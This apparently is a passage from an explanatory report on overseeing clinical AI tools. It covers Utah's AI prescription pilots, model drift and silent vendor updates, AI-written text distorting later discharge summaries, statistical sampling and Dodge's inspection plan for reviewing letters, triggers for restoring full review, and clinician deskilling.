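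Patients keep the right to sue. Doctronic's terms of service had included a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", which the office proposed deleting in its May memo. The state now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability and must insure themselves or carry malpractice cover that includes AI. These rules put more of the responsibility on the company, which is better placed to prevent errors than a doctor whose name the software adds to a prescription.

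### Where the pilots stand

Doctronic was still in phase one in August 2026, when Fierce Healthcare reported that the state and the board had set up a joint working group. Physicians were reviewing every renewal, so the state had not yet tested the reduced review that the agreement describes. The initial 12 months ended in October. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that any continuation requires a new decision.

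*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported on 9 October that the programme had grown to include pilots by Doctronic, Legion, August AI and Nolla Health, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. August AI also renews prescriptions, whereas Nolla's AI is allowed to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. The state excludes children, pregnant patients and severe cases, and does not allow acne drugs taken by mouth.

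The Utah Department of Commerce has also announced partnerships with outside evaluators, who will vet new proposals. Independent auditors and academic organisations will examine decision logs with patients' identities removed. These partnerships are the most important change since the Doctronic agreement, provided that the evaluators can also see the patients' medical records. If they have only the logs, they will judge each renewal on the same incomplete information as the AI.

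## Monitoring after review is reduced, and restoring it

Suppose the hypothetical hospital switches to a better tool that passes the hospital's test for reducing review. Most of the 1,000 monthly letters now go out unread, and experts check a random 100. *Drift* is any change in the tool, its users or the notes it reads that makes the test results unreliable.

Some changes start inside the hospital. A new ward brings its own abbreviations, and a new template may move allergies to a section that the tool handles badly. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that programs trained to detect negation may do worse as reporting styles change. New users also change the tool's input, since a surgeon who dictates in fragments produces different text from a physician who types full sentences. Staff may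 also start using the tool for kinds of letters nobody tested it on, such as transfers to nursing homes.

According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), no off-the-shelf software yet tracks a model's performance continuously, and most healthcare organisations rely on manual audits to detect drift.

### Silent model updates

Other changes come from outside, when the company that runs the model updates it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the address customers use can stay the same after such an update.

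Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* reports that GPT-4's accuracy in classifying what had happened to patients also differed significantly between September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025.

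In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine label their versions, but only five document a label that keeps a customer on one fixed version. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one evaluated in the published safety tests. One DeepSeek label, "deepseek-chat", pointed to ten successive releases over nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall assessed only what the companies make public, so a large customer may be able to get further assurances in a contract.

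Keeping the same version of the model isn't enough if the vendor can still change the prompt, the filters or the search program around it. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies disclose such changes as well. The hospital should ask for this disclosure in its contract, along with permission to run its own tests, because six of the nine companies have terms that could discourage outside testing.

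#### Rerunning old cases

The hospital can detect some updates by keeping a fixed set of old files and running them through the tool regularly. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests measuring the share of requests for which two versions choose a different outcome, such as answering or passing the case to a person:

*D* = cases with a different outcome / all cases in the test set

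Suppose the hospital has 200 test files, and the tool sends 40 of them to a clinician both before and after an update. They may not be the same 40 files. If the tool now sends six files that it used to release and releases six that it used to send, *D* is 12/200, or 6%, and someone should read those 12 drafts first.

This measure misses changes in the text itself. If the new version drops "possible" from a diagnosis and still releases the letter, *D* stays at zero. So the hospital also needs to compare the medicines, negations and hedges in each new draft with expert labels. *RADE* recommends testing on fresh cases too, since the old files can't show how the tool handles a new kind of note.

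*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that an update be blocked automatically if it fails such tests. This works only if the hospital can keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

#### Planned changes to medical devices

Under a 2022 amendment to US law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device manufacturer's "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, though other significant changes may still need one.

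*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that changing the model, the prompt or the documents it searches can alter a regulated product's behaviour even when the product's own code stays the same. A large enough shift may require a new assessment or a report to the regulator. A tool that only summarises notes may not count as a medical device, in which case these requirements do not protect the hospital. The hospital could borrow the FDA's approach by having the vendor list in the contract its planned changes and the tests for them.

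### Model-written text in the record

The letters also change what the tool reads, because a returning patient's record contains the summary that the tool wrote last time. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how such text affects later summaries. They added AI-written text to the records of 300 American hospital stays from before language models existed. Several models then wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the patient's stay.

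In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted AI summaries of the earlier notes until these made up 5% to 50% of the record. For comparison, they inserted equal amounts of either text copied from earlier notes or standard phrases in the same places. When the inserted text made up 50% of the record, another model rated summaries of the records with AI text 0.4 to 0.5 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than summaries of the records with copied text or standard phrases.

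The effect was modest, about half the ordinary variation between runs of the same model, but similarity to the clinicians' own summaries fell for all seven models tested. Having a model reword the copied notes made almost no difference, so the harm came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style. The later summaries became longer and included more statements that were absent from the clinicians' versions, but hardly any more that contradicted them, so some of the harm may be clutter.

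In the second, more worrying experiment, Liu and colleagues had a model add an unsupported diagnosis, worded as a possibility, to one note in each record. The main summarising model repeated it in 25% of summaries when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it rarely does. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31%. The models almost never turned the possibility into a definite diagnosis, and the usual quality scores barely changed.

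The two models with the highest accuracy ratings repeated the planted diagnosis most often. This makes sense, because a model that follows the record closely will also repeat the record's mistakes. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. The model had repeated seven of these, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

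Liu and colleagues added artificial text only once, so they could not measure how errors build up over repeated admissions. Even so, their result shows how the hospital's monthly check can miss errors. If an earlier AI letter put a false diagnosis in the record, experts who compare a new letter with that record will mark the same diagnosis as correct. The hospital should label AI-written text, and experts should trace important diagnoses back to a test result or a clinician's own note.

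### What a monthly sample can detect

If a share *p* of letters contains an error, the chance that a random sample of *n* letters includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The first two columns of results assume that experts find every error in the letters they check. The last column assumes that ordinary reviewers check the letters and find one error in three.

| True error rate | 50 letters, experts | 100 letters, experts | 100 letters, ordinary reviewers |
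|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 15% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 28% |
| 5% | 92% | 99% | 81% |

A monthly sample of 100 letters is therefore a poor way to detect serious errors. If one letter in 1,000 contains a serious error, there is a 30% chance that experts will find no serious errors in a year of samples.

Finding common errors is easier than telling whether they have become more frequent. Suppose 5% of letters normally contain a misreading, and the hospital investigates whenever ten or more letters in a monthly sample of 100 contain one. It would have a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the hospital would have only a 55% chance of noticing in the first month.

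The hospital can add daily counts that cover every letter and cost little to run. For example, software could count how often words such as "possible" appear in the notes and in the letters. If an update made the tool drop more hedges, the gap between the two counts could widen within a day, long before the next sample. The counts can't show which letters are wrong, but a wider gap would give the experts a reason to check.

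### One tool's failure as a warning to others

A hospital may use language models for many tasks, each with too few checked cases to reveal a problem. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose *capability-based monitoring*, which groups tools by shared abilities such as summarising, extracting or translating.

In their example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from recorded consultations and prepare discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report information missing from all three kinds of document. The reports about each kind look like isolated mistakes, but together they show that the model omits material when its input is too long. The hospital can then shorten the input for all three.

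To see how much pooling can help, suppose three tools each normally omit something important from 1% of their documents, and a shared fault raises that rate to 3%. Experts check 100 documents from each tool.

| | Alarm goes off at | False alarms | Fault in all three tools detected | Fault in one tool detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool's sample of 100 | 4 omissions | 2% | 35% | 35% |
| Pooled sample of 300 | 8 omissions | 1% | 68% | 13% |

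The pooled count is much better at detecting a shared fault, but good results from two tools can hide a fault in the third, so the hospital should watch both counts. It also has to define an omission the same way for every tool, or the pooled count will mean little.

Capability-based monitoring is still an untested proposal. Kellogg and colleagues, who published the final version in May 2026, analysed no data for it. They acknowledge that the list of abilities is incomplete, that nobody has set thresholds for raising an alarm, and that the same repair may not work for every task. They also expect the riskiest uses to still need their own monitoring. The basic idea is still sensible, and a hospital can start with a shared list of errors from all its tools.

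### A sampling plan from the factory

Factories faced a similar choice between checking everything and checking a sample. In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan that switches between the two according to what inspectors find. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the steps:

1. Check every item until *i* in a row have no defect.
2. Then check only a random fraction *f* of the items.
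3. At the first defect, return to checking every item and start the count again.

Dodge designed the plan for manufactured goods, so using it for letters relies on an analogy. The blog post *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (tianpan.co, 2026) applies a related factory method, which accepts or rejects whole batches, to the work of AI agents, but reports no trial.

Suppose each item has the same chance *p* of a defect, independently of the others, and inspectors find and correct every defect in the items they check. Two formulas then describe the plan in the long run:

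share checked: *F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

share still defective: *p* × (1 − *F*)

Two more give the average number of items that pass in each phase:

full checking: (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ) / (*p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

sampling: 1 / (*f* × *p*)

With *i* set at 50 and *f* at one in ten, full review of the hospital's original tool, which has a 5% error rate, lasts for 240 letters on average, and sampling lasts for the next 200. Reviewers read 59% of all letters, and about 2% of all letters still contain a misreading after review.

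#### When reviewers miss errors

If reviewers catch only a share *c* of the errors, some runs of letters they count as clean will contain errors. The error rate they observe is *p* × *c*, which replaces *p* in the formulas for the share checked and the length of each phase. The share of letters still wrong becomes *p* × (1 − *c* × *F*).

| Draft error rate | Letters read, perfect reviewers | Still wrong | Letters read, one in three caught | Still wrong |
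|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% | 12% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% | 20% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% | 38% | 8.7% |

If reviewers catch every error, a worse tool triggers enough extra review that fewer errors get out at a draft error rate of 10% than at 5%. This protection largely disappears if reviewers catch only one error in three. Because they miss errors, the hospital reads fewer letters. At a 5% error rate, full review ends after 79 letters on average instead of 240, and sampling lasts for 600 letters instead of 200.

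Requiring a longer clean run helps only a little. If *i* were 150, these reviewers would read 58% of the letters, but 4.0% would still be wrong. The hospital would do better to have experts check the letters, or to improve its ordinary review first.

#### Sudden changes and rare errors

The plan works best when the error rate is stable. With these settings and perfect reviewers, no stable error rate leaves more than about 2.2% of letters wrong in the long run. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still sets a limit if the rate varies, but a different one. Hryniewicz gives the formula:

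(1/*f* − 1) / (1/*f* + *i*)

For the hospital, this limit is 15%. It applies to the worst case, in which all 50 letters are correct during full review and every letter is wrong once sampling starts. On average, nine wrong letters go out before a reviewer samples the tenth. This worst case is unlikely, but a silent update just after full review ends could cause a milder version.

Rare errors are a bigger problem. If 0.5% of drafts contain a serious error and the plan counts only those, full review would end after an average of 57 letters, even if reviewers caught every error. Sampling would then continue for an average of 2,000 letters before a reviewer found a serious error. Those letters would contain about ten. A clean run of 50 letters is far too short to justify less review, so the hospital should use Dodge's plan only after the tool has passed the much larger test described earlier.

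The plan can also return to full review too often. At a 5% error rate, the hospital would do so about twice a month, which would make staffing difficult. Hryniewicz describes a later version that returns to full checking only if inspectors find a second defect soon after the first. That rule would suit minor misreadings, but a single serious error should still be enough to restore full review.

### When to restore full review

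The hospital should decide in advance what will restore full review, so that nobody has to argue for it during a busy week. Any of four events should restore it immediately.

| Trigger | What the hospital does first | When it can reduce review again |
|---|---|---|
| A serious error in a letter | Reads every letter of that type and searches earlier letters for the same fault | Someone has found and fixed the cause, and the tool still meets the limit |
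| A change to the model, prompt or search program | Reads every letter and reruns the fixed test files | The new version passes the original test |
| A new type of document | Reads every document of that type | That type passes the test by itself |
| A fall in the reviewers' catch rate below a set minimum | Has experts read every letter | Planted errors show that reviewers have improved |

A serious error doesn't prove that the tool has become worse, because a tool that just meets a limit of one serious error in 1,000 drafts will produce about one a month at this hospital. Full review gives the hospital time to find out whether the error was isolated or part of a pattern. If it was isolated and the total is still within the limit, the hospital can reduce review again without a new test.

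A fall in the catch rate is the easiest trigger to miss, because reviewers who miss more errors report fewer, which makes the tool look better. Only planted errors or a second reading by experts would reveal why fewer errors were reported. Giving the same reviewers more letters would not solve the problem, so experts have to take over the review.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for a stop, and a plan for reverting to the previous software version. At the hospital, two wrong follow-up dates in a month might prompt an investigation, while a wrong dose of a blood thinner would stop the tool from releasing letters that no one has reviewed that day.

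#### Letters that have already gone out

Restoring review protects only future patients. In the batch method that tianpan.co describes, when a sample contains too many defects, people correct them and also check the whole batch and the process's recent output. If an update on the first of the month introduced a fault and the hospital noticed on the twentieth, about 650 letters would already have gone out. Reading them all would take 65 hours, so the hospital should first search for letters with the same drug, phrase or template. To do this, it needs a log of which version produced each letter.

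The hospital also has to know in advance who will supply the extra 90 hours a month for full review. If nobody can, it should switch the tool off and have doctors write the letters themselves.

### Keeping the skill to review

Doctors can take over only if they can still do the work. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that clinicians who rely on a tool for a long time may get worse at the task without it. It also notes that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. A doctor who no longer writes discharge letters may therefore remember less about each patient, and so be less likely to notice when a letter leaves something out.

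The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Looking for growths on a screen is also very different from checking a letter, but the result shows that hospitals should measure skill rather than assume it lasts.

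Even doctors who keep their skill may check less carefully when errors are rare. Planted errors would detect both problems but would not distinguish lost skill from less careful checking. If doctors also did badly when asked to write a letter from scratch, lost skill would be the more likely cause.

Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI, because lost skills make it harder to switch off a failing tool. If each of the hospital's 50 doctors wrote one letter a month unaided, these letters would make up 5% of the total. Experts could label them alongside the tool's letters, which would also give the hospital an up-to-date measure of how often its doctors make mistakes. The extra writing would take up some of the time that the tool saves, and the hospital should weigh this against the benefits of reducing review.
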